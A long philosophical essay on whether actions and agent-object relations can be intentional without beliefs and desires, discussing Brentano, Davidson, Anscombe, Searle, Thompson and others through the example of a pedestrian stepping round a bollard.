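# Non-mental intentionality: whether actions and agent-object relations can be intentional without beliefs and desires

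## The two meanings of "intentional" and the case of avoiding an obstacle

In philosophy, intentionality means being about something or directed at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses it as "aboutness" and gives the examples of a thought about a piano and a remark about cigars. Beliefs, memories, regrets and wishes have it too. The usual view is that all intentionality comes from minds. Non-mental intentionality would be an exception, because an action, or the working relation between an agent and an object, would be directed at something without getting that directedness from a mental state.

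The idea of non-mental intentionality is tempting in ordinary cases, such as when someone deep in conversation steps around a bollard in the street. The step is not an accident, and it clearly has to do with the bollard, but the walker may not have thought about the bollard at all.

### One word, two senses

In everyday English, an act is intentional if somebody does it on purpose. The philosopher Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, separates this ordinary sense, which applies to actions, from the philosophical one, which applies to states that represent or are about other things. A belief that it is raining is intentional only in the philosophical sense, because it is about the weather but nobody holds it on purpose.

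People confuse the two senses partly because of the word's history. "Intend" comes from a Latin phrase for aiming a bow, and people still picture the mind as aiming at a target. A better reason is that an intention is itself about something. As Allen notes, a person can intend to capture a unicorn. If an intention is what makes an action purposeful, then every purposeful action also involves aboutness, and it is easy to lose track of whether purpose or aboutness is being discussed.

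Philosophers disagree about how closely the two meanings are connected. John Searle, quoted by Zaibert (2003) in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, warned that the "obvious pun" on "intention" and "intentionality" misleads people into giving intentions a special place in the theory of aboutness. For Searle, intentions are one kind of directed state among many. Elizabeth Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, took nearly the opposite view, holding that intentionality gets its name from intention and that we already know its characteristic features from what people do on purpose. If she is right, looking for aboutness in actions is less eccentric than it sounds, though the shared features don't prove that an action has aboutness of its own.

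Zaibert discusses a puzzle about "intentional" in the sense of "on purpose". Brown rolls a die, hoping for a six, and gets one, but we don't say that he threw the six intentionally. He then loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at Smith, hoping to kill him. If Smith dies, we do say that Brown killed him intentionally, though the odds were the same. Zaibert's answer is that we use the word to blame Brown for the killing, but only to describe how he acted when he rolled the die. Nobody blames a pedestrian for stepping round a bollard, so the descriptive use is the relevant one here.

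### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it specifies, which determines when it is true, accurate or satisfied. The belief that the door is shut and the desire that it be shut have the same content but differ in what philosophers call direction of fit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* includes Anscombe's example of a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as instructions, while a detective following the shopper writes a list of what goes into the bag. If the shopper's list doesn't match the bag, the shopper has made a mistake and has to change what is in the bag. If the detective's list doesn't match, the detective has to correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because a belief that doesn't match the world is at fault (a "mind-to-world" fit). Desires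 and intentions are like the shopper's list because the world has to change to satisfy them.

Intentions are more than strong desires. Zaibert points out that people can want a beautiful day tomorrow but can't intend one, because they can intend only what they might do themselves. Intentions also settle what to do, but someone can want clean teeth, know that this takes a trip to the dentist, and still stay at home for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses this example to illustrate why many philosophers now think that beliefs and desires alone can't account for what people do. Donald Davidson's theory of action, the best known, began with only beliefs and desires. It held that an action is intentional because a belief and a desire gave the agent a reason for it and also caused it.

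### Brentano's thesis

Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He argued that everything mental is directed at an object. There is no loving without something loved, and no judging without something affirmed or denied. He also wrote, "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." "Brentano's thesis" usually refers to the claim that all mental states, and only mental states, have this directedness.

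Tim Crane, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), separates the claim that all mental states are directed at things from the claim that only mental states are. Pains and anxiety about nothing in particular are the problem for the first claim, which matters little to the bollard case. The second matters more, because if only mental states are directed at things, the sidestep can be about the bollard only through some state of the walker's mind.

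A book has no mind, yet its sentences are about things, so it seems to be a counterexample to the thesis that only minds have intentionality. The standard reply is that the sentences have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who write and read them. This reply narrows the thesis to the claim that only minds have original intentionality, the kind that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The remaining question is whether anything without a mind has original intentionality.

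Crane finds that question awkward because, if we came across something with original intentionality, it is hard to see what more we would need before saying that it had a mind. If we talk that way, no discovery could count against the amended thesis. Crane does allow one way that original intentionality could exist without a mind. Some philosophers hope to find the basis of aboutness in causal patterns that are not themselves mental, on the model of smoke meaning fire.

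### How to tell whether something is about an object

Brentano noticed that this is an odd relation. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. But when somebody thinks of something, he observed in 1911, only the thinker has to exist, and he suggested that thinking might better be called "quasi-relational". This remark gives the first of the usual tests of aboutness, that the object need not exist. In Anscombe's example, it is true that the Greeks worshipped Zeus even though Zeus doesn't exist, but they could not have bitten him, because a thing has to exist to be bitten.

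The next test is whether directedness can hold under one description but not under another. The ancient Greeks thought that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not, although both names refer to Venus. The remaining test is the possibility of error or failure, as when a belief is false or an intention goes unfulfilled.

Anscombe found the same features in action. A man may use a pen on purpose without using Smith's pen on purpose, even if the pen is Smith's. When someone makes a slip of the tongue, the act they intended never takes place. Intentions can also be indefinite in a way that events cannot. Someone may mean to put a book down on the table without meaning to put it at any particular spot, but the book has to land at a particular spot. The entry on intention in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of the dependence on description, in which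 a man, like Oedipus, intentionally strikes a person and unintentionally strikes his own father with a single blow.

All of these tests have exceptions. In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm recast them as tests on the sentences we use to report mental states, and philosophers soon found many counterexamples. Knowledge is surely about something, yet it can't be false as belief can, because nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did. Plain seeing also fails the description test. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Ajar, whatever they believed, because "Ajar" was Gary's other name. And some sentences pass the description test without reporting anything mental. Allen gives an example from W. V. Quine, adapted here to the current count of eight planets. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not necessarily so. The tests are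 better treated as signs of intentionality than as a definition of it.

Actions show some of the symptoms of intentionality. Anscombe imagines a hunter who aims at what he takes to be a stag, fires, and hits his father. In one sense he aimed at his father, since that is where the gun was pointing, but in another sense he aimed at a stag, although there was no stag. So "aim at" can take an object that doesn't exist, and it matters how we describe the object. Anscombe therefore lists "to shoot at" with "to think of" and "to worship".

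A defender of Brentano can reply to this apparent counterexample that the man believed there was a stag in front of him, and that his aiming may have got its object from that belief. The tests can show that an action has an object in the relevant sense, but not where that object came from. Many actions also fail the tests. Allen contrasts wanting to ride a unicorn, which is possible, with riding one, which isn't, and he groups kicking and eating with riding. Stepping round a bollard seems to belong in the same group, since there has to be a bollard to step round. Whether a relation between an agent and an object could ever pass the tests is one of the harder problems for anyone who believes in non-mental intentionality.

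### A pedestrian, a robot and a river

Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, tested whether people steer around things they haven't noticed. They put a signboard in the middle of a campus path and watched 141 people walk past it. Nobody hit it. Observers stopped the walkers 15 feet further on, with their backs to the board, and asked what they had passed. Of the 43 people who had been talking on a phone, 27 agreed to answer, and only 17 of those knew they had passed a signboard. Among walkers not using a phone, 75 of 90 knew. The phone talkers also steered later. Eleven of the 43 waited until they were within five feet of the board, compared with 10 of the 98 others.

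So distracted walkers do exist, though they are a minority. But as Hyman and colleagues acknowledge, the walkers may have noticed the board and forgotten it a few seconds later. To address this, they ran a second study in which they clipped three dollar bills to a branch hanging at head height over a path. Of 396 people, 12 walked into the branch. Only 4 of the 63 people using a phone stopped for the money, compared with 66 of the 333 others. This makes forgetting a less likely explanation, but stopping for the money is slightly different from noticing the obstacle, since a person can see the branch and miss the money, or see the money and keep walking.

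Even a walker who was wholly unaware of the bollard might have had a belief about it, because most philosophers and psychologists now accept that mental states can be unconscious. Brentano rejected unconscious mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*, he thought that every mental act includes some awareness of itself, so he would have had to say that the walker perceived the bollard very faintly but consciously, or did not perceive it at all.

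We can also ask whether the sidestep was on purpose. Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and she held that the question does not apply when agents are unaware of what they are doing. But a walker could be aware of stepping to the left and unaware of the bollard, or unaware of both and still be walking to the station on purpose. A theory may treat these cases differently.

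The case changes if a small robot takes the pedestrian's place. The robot sends out pulses of sound, times the echoes, and turns when an echo comes back soon enough. It keeps no map and no record of the wall it has just avoided. One might say that it turned because of the wall and that the turn was about the wall. The closest examples in the philosophical literature are instruments such as the compass and the thermometer, which carry information about their surroundings because a law of nature connects their states with something outside them. A compass even passes a version of the description test. It indicates where the North Pole is without indicating where polar bears live, even if they live there, because no law connects the bears to the Pole. But a lawful correlation leaves no room for error, and it is doubtful that something represents if it can't misrepresent. The robot does seem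 able to make errors, since a heavy curtain may absorb the echo and the robot will then drive into it. But it is hard to say whether that failure is the robot's or its engineers'. They built it to avoid walls, so its purpose may come from them, much as a sentence gets its meaning from its writer.

The third case is a river that bends round a rock. Seen from above, its path could match the walker's. An old distinction separates the way a fire acts on a log from the way a cat stalks a bird. The river is like the fire, since nothing has gone wrong if it floods the rock or wears it away. This makes the river a useful control, because a theory that counts its course as directed at the rock defines directedness too broadly to be useful.

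### Three claims

The phrase "intentional without beliefs and desires" can cover any of three claims, each further from the usual view than the one before.

1. An action can be on purpose without a belief and a desire causing it.
2. The action, or the relation between agent and object, is itself about the object.
3. A thing with no mind can stand in such a relation.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Some philosophers explain an action by the goal it serves and deny that such an explanation implicitly cites earlier mental causes. They accept the first claim, but they can still agree with Brentano that only minds are directed at anything. Others may hold that a skilled human body is directed at the things it handles, without any belief making it so, but refuse to say the same of a sonar robot. Nor does accepting a later claim strictly entail accepting the earlier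 ones. Someone can hold that the sidestep is itself about the bollard and still grant that a belief and a desire caused it.

Crane's worry is most serious for the last claim, that something without a mind can have original intentionality. If having original intentionality is enough for having a mind, this claim is false by definition. The claim is open to debate only if "no mind" means something we could establish separately, such as having no beliefs, desires or experiences. The sonar robot is then a fair test case, and anyone who thinks it is directed at the wall has to explain what it has that the river lacks.

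## The view that beliefs, desires and intentions make an action intentional

On the most widely held theory of action, people act on purpose when the right mental states cause what they do. If so, the walker who steps round the bollard on purpose must have wanted something and believed something, however fleetingly. Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963, in a paper he later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not explain the kneeling by naming its cause.

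A. I. Melden argued that wanting to signal a turn cannot cause someone to signal it intentionally. A cause has to be logically distinct from its effect, and he thought these two are not, since nobody intentionally signals a turn without wanting to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Davidson's reply with sunburn. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but this logical link is between our descriptions of the sun and the burn, which are separate things even though one causes the other.

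### The primary reason

Davidson explained an action by its "primary reason", which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral principles and passing fancies. A person can have one without approving of the action, as a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. Davidson also let knowing, perceiving, noticing or remembering take the place of the belief.

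In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. This desire and belief don't explain why he alerted the prowler, since he had no thought of a prowler, so his action was not intentional under the description "alerting the prowler".

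For this reason Davidson tied the primary reason to a description. The agent has a pro attitude towards actions with some property, and believes that this action, under a particular description, has that property. As Ferrero points out in *Intention*, the desire is only for light by some means or other. Only the belief singles out this flipping of this switch, and so fixes the description under which the action is intentional. Ferrero adds that an action also seems to be intentional under the description of its goal, provided it succeeds.

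Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips a switch only to test the circuit, and who foresees that the bulb will light up the room but doesn't care. Davidson's account does not settle whether the electrician lights up the room intentionally. If the switch is stuck, the person neither flips it nor lights up anything, and perhaps all they do intentionally is move a finger.

### The argument from "because"

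Davidson holds that the belief and the desire must cause the action, not just make sense of it, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of attitudes would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, this is true because the first pair caused him to go and the second did not.

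Melden suggested that we explain an action by describing it more fully, so that "raising his arm" becomes "signalling a turn". Davidson thought that this left out the most important thing, which is whether the agent acted for the reason he had. A driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise his arm, but he may raise it to wave to a friend.

This argument is strong but not conclusive. Davidson offered the causal account as the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative". If someone can explain the difference between Larry's two reasons without appealing to causes, the argument loses its force. Philosophers who explain actions by their goals have tried to do this.

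Another objection is that beliefs and desires are lasting states, while an action happens at a particular moment. Davidson replied that the onset of a state is an event. For example, a driver signals when he notices his turn coming up. This noticing need not amount to an experience. Davidson added that in a continuing activity such as driving, fairly fixed purposes and habits direct the whole activity, and a steady supply of information lets us adjust what we are doing.

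### Stepping round the bollard

The walker fits this account well if they are paying some attention. They want to get to the station without hurting themselves, they notice the bollard, and they believe that a step to the left will clear it. We could describe the movement as stepping left, as going round the bollard or, if a bicycle is coming, as getting in a cyclist's way. If the walker didn't know the cyclist was there, the movement is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. The step is about the bollard only because the noticing and the belief are about it.

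A more distracted walker may have registered only that something was in the way. That walker intentionally avoided an obstacle but did not intentionally avoid a bollard.

The case of a walker who registered nothing is harder, but Davidson's discussion of shoelaces suggests an answer. Most people who tie their shoelaces can't say how their fingers move. Davidson argued that they still know what they are doing under one description, which is that they are moving their bodies in just the way required to tie their shoelaces. Similarly, the walker may know that they are moving their legs in whatever way it takes to get to the station, and the sidestep is intentional under that description.

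But the description doesn't mention the bollard. Davidson's theory can therefore treat the sidestep as done on purpose without treating it as directed at the bollard. Anyone who thinks it is directed at the bollard has to explain that directedness in some other way.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson also found a serious problem for his own theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They caused the movement and were the right kind of attitudes to explain why he would let go, but he did not let go intentionally.

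The same thing could happen in the street. Someone sees that they are about to walk into a bollard and wants to avoid it. The thought frightens them so much that they stumble sideways and miss it.

In these cases the trouble arises between the attitudes and the movement, but it can also arise between the movement and its result. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired on purpose and got what he wanted, but it is hard to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

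The climber's case is harder than that of the pigs. We can handle the pigs by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan, but nothing outside the climber went wrong. We could also require that his attitudes first cause a desire to loosen his grip, but that desire might unnerve him too, and we would still have to ask how it caused the movement. Davidson concluded that an action is intentional if the right attitudes cause it "in the right way", and he despaired of saying what the right way is.

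Later philosophers have been more hopeful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their proposals. Alfred Mele requires the intention to cause the action immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently, but the frightened climber would not. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look at what comes before an action, because what matters is whether something guides the movement while it is happening.

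The proposals about sensitivity and guidance are the most convincing, and they fit the bollard example well. An ordinary sidestep is longer if the bollard is wider, but a frightened stumble doesn't adjust in this way. However, these proposals also change the theory. If guidance makes the sidestep intentional, we need to know what guides it, and it is not obvious that a belief and a desire are precise enough to guide a foot.

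The climber example shows that a belief and a desire can cause a fitting movement without making it intentional. Acting on purpose therefore can't be defined as having such causes, unless someone can specify the right way for them to cause the movement without already relying on the idea of purpose. The example doesn't show that people can act on purpose without beliefs and desires. Ferrero explains that it didn't much trouble Davidson, because he never expected the vocabulary of reasons to translate into the vocabulary of causal laws.

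### Acting without thinking

People do most things without deliberating, and a causal theory has to cover these actions too. Davidson did not think that agents run through their reasons before they act. Someone who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste need not have told themselves that sage improves stews. It is enough that they want a tastier stew, believe that sage will help, and could have reasoned from these attitudes to the conclusion that adding sage was desirable if they had been aware of them and had the time. Philosophers often call such unspoken beliefs tacit.

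This is clearly partly right, since people believe many things that they aren't thinking about, and the cook would readily say why the sage went in. The walker may be different, because some of the phone users whom Hyman and colleagues stopped did not know that they had just passed a signboard. A defender of the theory can say that they had a tacit belief about it. But if the only evidence for that belief is that they walked round the board, then "tacit belief" is just a name for whatever steered them, and the claim that purposeful actions come from beliefs is no longer a discovery.

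John Searle deals with unthinking action differently. *Minds Brains and Science* (Searle 1986) distinguishes prior intentions, which we form before we act, from intentions in action, which we have while we are acting. In a normal conversation, people don't plan their next sentence, but according to Searle they still have an intention, which comes with the speaking. John McDowell (2011) agrees that one can act intentionally on the spur of the moment with no prior intention.

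For Searle, an action has a mental part and a physical part. The mental part is the intention in action, which represents and causes the bodily movement. He supports this with cases in which only one part is present. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated his patients' motor cortex, their limbs moved without an intention in action, and the patients insisted that they had not moved them. William James describes a patient with an anaesthetised arm who was told to raise it in a dark room while somebody held it at his side. The patient had the intention to raise his arm and was surprised to learn that it had not gone up.

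These cases show that trying and moving are different. But James's patient was carrying out an instruction, so he had good reason to be thinking about his arm. The case doesn't show that a walker absorbed in conversation has a separate intention for each step he takes. It is also unclear what such an intention would specify. Searle says that a man walking to Hyde Park may also be getting closer to Patagonia, but that his intention determines which of these he is really doing. If the walker's intention in action is only to walk to the station, it leaves out the bollard, just as Davidson's dull description does. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, says that Searle's distinction solves several problems for early causal theories, but that we then have to say what intentions in action contain. She draws on the neuroscience of movement to help answer this.

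Searle thought that nobody has an intention all by itself. Someone who intends to drive from London to Oxford must have many beliefs and other intentions, which Searle called the Network. In his view the Network shades off into the Background, which consists of abilities and ways of doing things, such as being able to walk or keep one's balance. These abilities make it possible to have and carry out intentions, but they don't represent anything and are not directed at anything.

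This is a large concession, because every action then depends on something that is not a representation. It also makes it unclear whether stepping round the bollard is about the bollard. If stepping round things is a Background ability, it needs no representation of the bollard, and so on Searle's principles the ability is not about the bollard. For the sidestep to be about the bollard, some intention must govern it. Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that skilled activity mostly goes on without such intentions, argued with Searle about this for years.

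### Motor representations

Motor representations may fall between an intention and a bare ability. Neuroscientists use the term for states of the movement system that help to plan and control what the body does. Most philosophers of action have treated these states as no more relevant to an action's purpose than the structure of the muscles. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue instead that a motor representation can give an action its purpose.

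They begin by asking whether motor representations concern only the movement of joints and muscles, or also outcomes such as grasping. Some experiments keep the outcome the same and change the movement, such as grasping with the hand or the mouth, or with ordinary pliers or reverse pliers, which grip when the hand opens. Others keep the movement the same and change the outcome, for instance by comparing grasping food to eat it with grasping it to put it somewhere. In both kinds of experiment, some signs of activity in the motor system correlated with the outcome and not with the details of the movement.

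A state can carry information about something without representing it, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia also argue that the motor system uses this information. How someone should take hold of a heavy frying pan depends on whether they are going to carry it or empty it. During the movement, the system predicts what will happen and makes corrections. The human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways, so doing this joint by joint would be very laborious. Butterfill and Sinigaglia infer that some motor representations specify outcomes. These representations also help cause the action, in a way that normally brings about the outcome. On the usual view, this is how an intention makes an action purposeful, so a motor representation should be able to do it too.

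Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that these states are not intentions because they have a different format. A line on a map and a set of written directions can have the same content, a particular route, but represent it in different formats. The format affects what people can easily do with the representation. For example, it is easier to count river crossings on a map than from written directions.

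They look for similar differences in the mind. Imagining moving an object, as a diver might rehearse a dive, takes people about as long as really moving it, and awkward movements take more effort to imagine. In one kind of experiment, people see a picture of a rotated hand and judge whether it is a left or a right hand. They make more mistakes when the position would be uncomfortable for a real hand. Rotated letters produce no such effect. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, show no such difference between hands and letters when they do the same tasks with the same pictures, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because hands and letters are different things to think about.

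This evidence distinguishes motor representations from visual ones. To distinguish them from intentions, Butterfill and Sinigaglia compare a former basketball player imagining a shot with someone who has only read about the game. The player's imagining is subject to the limits of the body, whereas anyone reading or thinking can suppose that they have arms ten feet long. Intentions resemble thinking, because a person can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which ones, and it is hard to see how a motor representation could specify that. Unlike intentions, motor representations also cannot serve as premises or conclusions when people reason about what to do.

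The argument is persuasive, though its last step depends more on reflection about kinds of imagining than on experiment. It also creates a new problem. If a person intends to pull a lever, and their motor system represents reaching for it and pulling it, something must explain why the intention and the motor representation match when their formats are so different. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that some intentions get their content from motor representations. Just as "Follow this route" can pick out a route by relying on a map, someone can rehearse a movement in imagination and think, "Do that." They offer this as a workable solution, without claiming to have ruled out others.

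If they are right, an action can get its purpose from an inner state other than a belief, desire or intention. That state is still a representation, so this is not yet non-mental intentionality. The distracted walker may have a motor representation of a step that clears the bollard without having any belief about the bollard. However, most of the experiments concern objects that people grasp, and a bollard is something to avoid. Experiments on how people steer and reach could partly settle whether the movement system has to represent obstacles at all.

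### Whether beliefs and desires are necessary or sufficient

McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, rejects the belief-desire theory altogether. He argues that beliefs and desires are not necessary, because animals and babies act without beliefs about which movements will get them what they want. Adults often do so too, as when they walk into the next room without considering alternatives or concluding that putting one foot in front of the other will work. His other examples are humming, pulling one's ear lobes, shifting about in bed and sleepwalking. He also argues that beliefs and desires are not sufficient. Apart from deviant chains, a man may want a beer and believe that there is one in the kitchen, but not go because he is too lazy or is trying to drink less. McGinn concludes that actions come from the will, and that nobody knows what the will is.

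Davidson has a good reply to much of this. He said that if people who want a beer and know where to find one go and get it for that reason, the want and the belief caused them to go. He didn't say that everyone with that want and belief will go. Nor did he require anyone to weigh up ways of crossing a room. People who say they are humming "for no reason" usually mean that they have no further reason beyond feeling like it. A defender can also deny that sleepwalkers act on purpose. Bringing in the will doesn't help much. If an act of will is itself an action, we need to know what makes it one, and if it isn't, we have explained action by something more obscure.

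But the reply depends on using "belief" and "desire" very broadly. The thesis *Non-propositional intentionality* points out that explanations of action, including Davidson's own, cite many states that don't seem to be either. Noticing is one example, because to believe is to believe that something is so, whereas a person can apparently just notice a bollard. Babies and animals raise the same problem for the theory, since they plainly notice things and go after them, but it is much less clear that they have beliefs about means and ends.

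So it seems better to give up the claim that every purposeful action needs a belief and a desire. A defender can say instead that some contentful state of the agent must guide the movement, which may be a belief, an intention in action or a motor representation. This claim is harder to refute with examples of unthinking action, and it better explains the climber, whose attitudes set off a movement that nothing in him was guiding. Its weakness is that a state could meet the requirement merely by steering the body. The defender must then either explain why the state that turns the sonar robot away from a wall is not contentful or accept that it is.

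## The view that purpose is found in the structure of the action

If the right belief and desire can cause a movement without making it intentional, perhaps we should stop looking for a special cause. Elizabeth Anscombe had proposed an alternative in *Intention* (1957), six years before Davidson's paper. She argued that when we call an action intentional, we are saying that it has a certain order, in which the agent does one thing in order to do another, rather than mentioning an extra feature it had at the time.

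### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's "Why?" test, the relevant sense of the question is the one whose answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this could be circular, because to explain that sense of "Why?" is to explain what a reason for acting is. In an example reproduced in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made them jump. That answers a question "Why?", but it gives a cause rather than a reason. Coming before the action doesn't distinguish causes from reasons, since "He killed my father" refers to something earlier and is a reason for killing him.

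Anscombe identifies the relevant sense of the question "Why?" by distinguishing answers that accept the question from answers that reject it. Someone who says "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects it, while someone who says "For no particular reason" accepts it, so people can doodle intentionally without any further aim. But she adds that if "For no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

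In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and about his hope that better men will take power. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his shadow falls on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

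All of these descriptions are true, but the question "Why?" applies to only some of them. He is moving his arm because he is operating the pump, operating the pump because he is filling the cistern, and filling the cistern because he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives his intention in doing it under the previous description. If we ask why he is clicking out a rhythm, he will say he didn't know he was, so he isn't doing that intentionally.

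If the pumper knows about the poison but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job", Anscombe says he hasn't given the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional. Davidson's theory had left the electrician's similar case open. Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say about it, and rejects the idea that an inner act of intending decides it.

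Davidson and Anscombe agree that this is a single action, but they disagree about what makes some of its descriptions intentional. Anscombe thinks it is the order of the descriptions. She warns that this order is not an account of what goes through the agent's mind, since it would be absurd to suppose that the man recites the steps to himself as he pumps. She also argues that no extra feature of the movement could make a description intentional, because nothing in a muscular contraction settles which description is the intentional one. This is a good argument against a bare act of will but a weaker one against Davidson, because a belief can single out a description.

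An attentive walker's sidestep has the same order as the pumping. They move their left foot because they are going round the bollard, and they are going round it because they are walking to the station. If they haven't noticed the bollard, the middle description is no longer part of that order. Anscombe's account then implies much the same as Davidson's, that they are walking to the station on purpose but not avoiding the bollard on purpose.

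### Explaining one action by another

Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's idea in his book *Life and Action* (2008). If we ask a cook "Why are you breaking eggs?", she may answer "Because I'm making an omelette." Thompson calls this a naive explanation, since it explains one action by another. A sophisticated explanation cites a mental state, as in "because I want an omelette". Thompson thinks that naive explanations are more fundamental, rather than shorthand for sophisticated ones. According to Hurley's (2009) review of the book, also titled *Life and Action*, Thompson's view is that we explain an action by placing it in a process that is still developing.

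Thompson supports this with a point about grammar. We can say "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school", but "because I walked to school" doesn't give a reason in the same way. Only something unfinished can explain the action. He thinks this is also true of wants and intentions. People believe that something is so, but they intend to do something. Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, reviews attempts to turn "I intend to walk to school" into an attitude towards a proposition. "I intend that I walk to school" sounds like a plan to form a habit. "I intend that I am walking to school" sounds as if the speaker doesn't mind whether they arrive. Thompson concludes that "wanting to cross the street", "intending to cross it" and "crossing it" all describe a single process at different stages.

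English grammar is weak support for this claim. Speaks points out that someone can intend to be taller than Michael Jordan, which is not a process, and that a fan's strongest desire may be that Notre Dame win another title.

Another argument concerns the parts of an action. When someone pushes a stone across a yard, they push it halfway because they are pushing it all the way, and they push it a quarter of the way because they are pushing it halfway. Every stretch contains a shorter one. *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009) turns this into a definition on which a person is doing X intentionally just when they are doing some Y because they are doing X. So anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many things intentionally. Thompson accepts this and says it seems impossible only if we assume that people must think of each action before they do it.

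Failed actions are a harder case for Thompson. Someone fetches a knife and says that they are making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly. If they aren't making a sandwich, making one can't explain why they fetched the knife, but wanting to make one can. It would be odd if the reason were a desire in this case and an action whenever there was jelly. Thompson replies that, by the same argument, nobody would ever have a reason to fetch a knife, only to try to fetch one, since all the knives might be dirty. Speaks observes that this reply may show that the argument goes wrong, but not where. Thompson's better reply is that wanting to make a sandwich is already an early stage of the same process as making one, so the two explanations are not so different, but this depends on the argument from grammar.

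Thompson imagines a society with only naive explanations, whose members could even say that a man taking a nap is organising the peasants. They might then learn to say that someone is "going to" do something, and later introduce words such as "want" and "intend" for cases in which it is doubtful that the person will do it. This shows that talk of wants could have grown out of talk of actions, but not that wants depend on actions. *Some objections to naive action theory* (Speaks 2009) argues that we can equally imagine a society with only sophisticated explanations. Hurley worries instead that if making an omelette is what justifies breaking the eggs, something has to justify making the omelette, and citing another action only postpones the question.

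Although a naive explanation names no mental state, Thompson holds that if someone is doing X, in the relevant sense, it follows that they are trying to do X, intend to do it, and want to do it. But he denies that trying, intending and wanting are separate states that turn a mere movement into an action.

### Spiders, idle tongues and torn photographs

Other philosophers have looked for cases in which beliefs and desires are missing. Harry Frankfurt's example, from 1978, is a spider walking across a table. Its legs might make the same movements if a boy had tied strings to them and were pulling, but then the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a person raising an arm and having it lifted. If so, we can't explain the contrast by citing abilities that spiders lack. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* describes his proposal as the view that a movement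 is an action if the agent is in control of it, whatever caused it. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the pedals for a minute, but is still guiding the car if ready to intervene.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the obvious objection that spiders may have intentions. Frankfurt could accept this, as long as we can tell that a spider is walking without first finding out whether it has them. It is harder to say what makes the guidance the spider's own. Our pupils widen in the dark, which serves a purpose, but Frankfurt held that a mechanism, rather than the person, guides them. Nobody has a simple test for telling the two kinds of guidance apart in a spider, let alone in a sonar robot.

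Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns action, not intentional action. Frankfurt reserved the term "intentional action" for what an agent does more or less deliberately or self-consciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise places the spider's goal-directed activity below intentional action. So the spider shows that a movement can have a purpose without deliberation, and perhaps without belief, but it isn't an example of a creature acting intentionally without mental states.

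Brian O'Shaughnessy described acts he called sub-intentional. For example, a person reading a book may notice that they have been running their tongue along their teeth. The movement isn't a reflex or spasm, and they can stop it as soon as they notice it. But they weren't trying to achieve anything by it, and they didn't know they were doing it until then. O'Shaughnessy concluded that such movements are actions but are not intentional under any description, which contradicts Davidson's claim that every action is intentional under at least one.

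The tongue movement is not intentional by Anscombe's test, because the reader would say "I wasn't aware I was doing that." It is therefore a counterexample to a theory of action in general, but not to the claim that intentional actions need beliefs and desires. O'Shaughnessy also thought that such movements involve the mind, since he held that all bodily action involves trying, which he took to be a mental event. The unaware walker's case is slightly different from the reader's, because the sidestep is part of a walk that has a purpose, while the tongue movement isn't part of any larger action.

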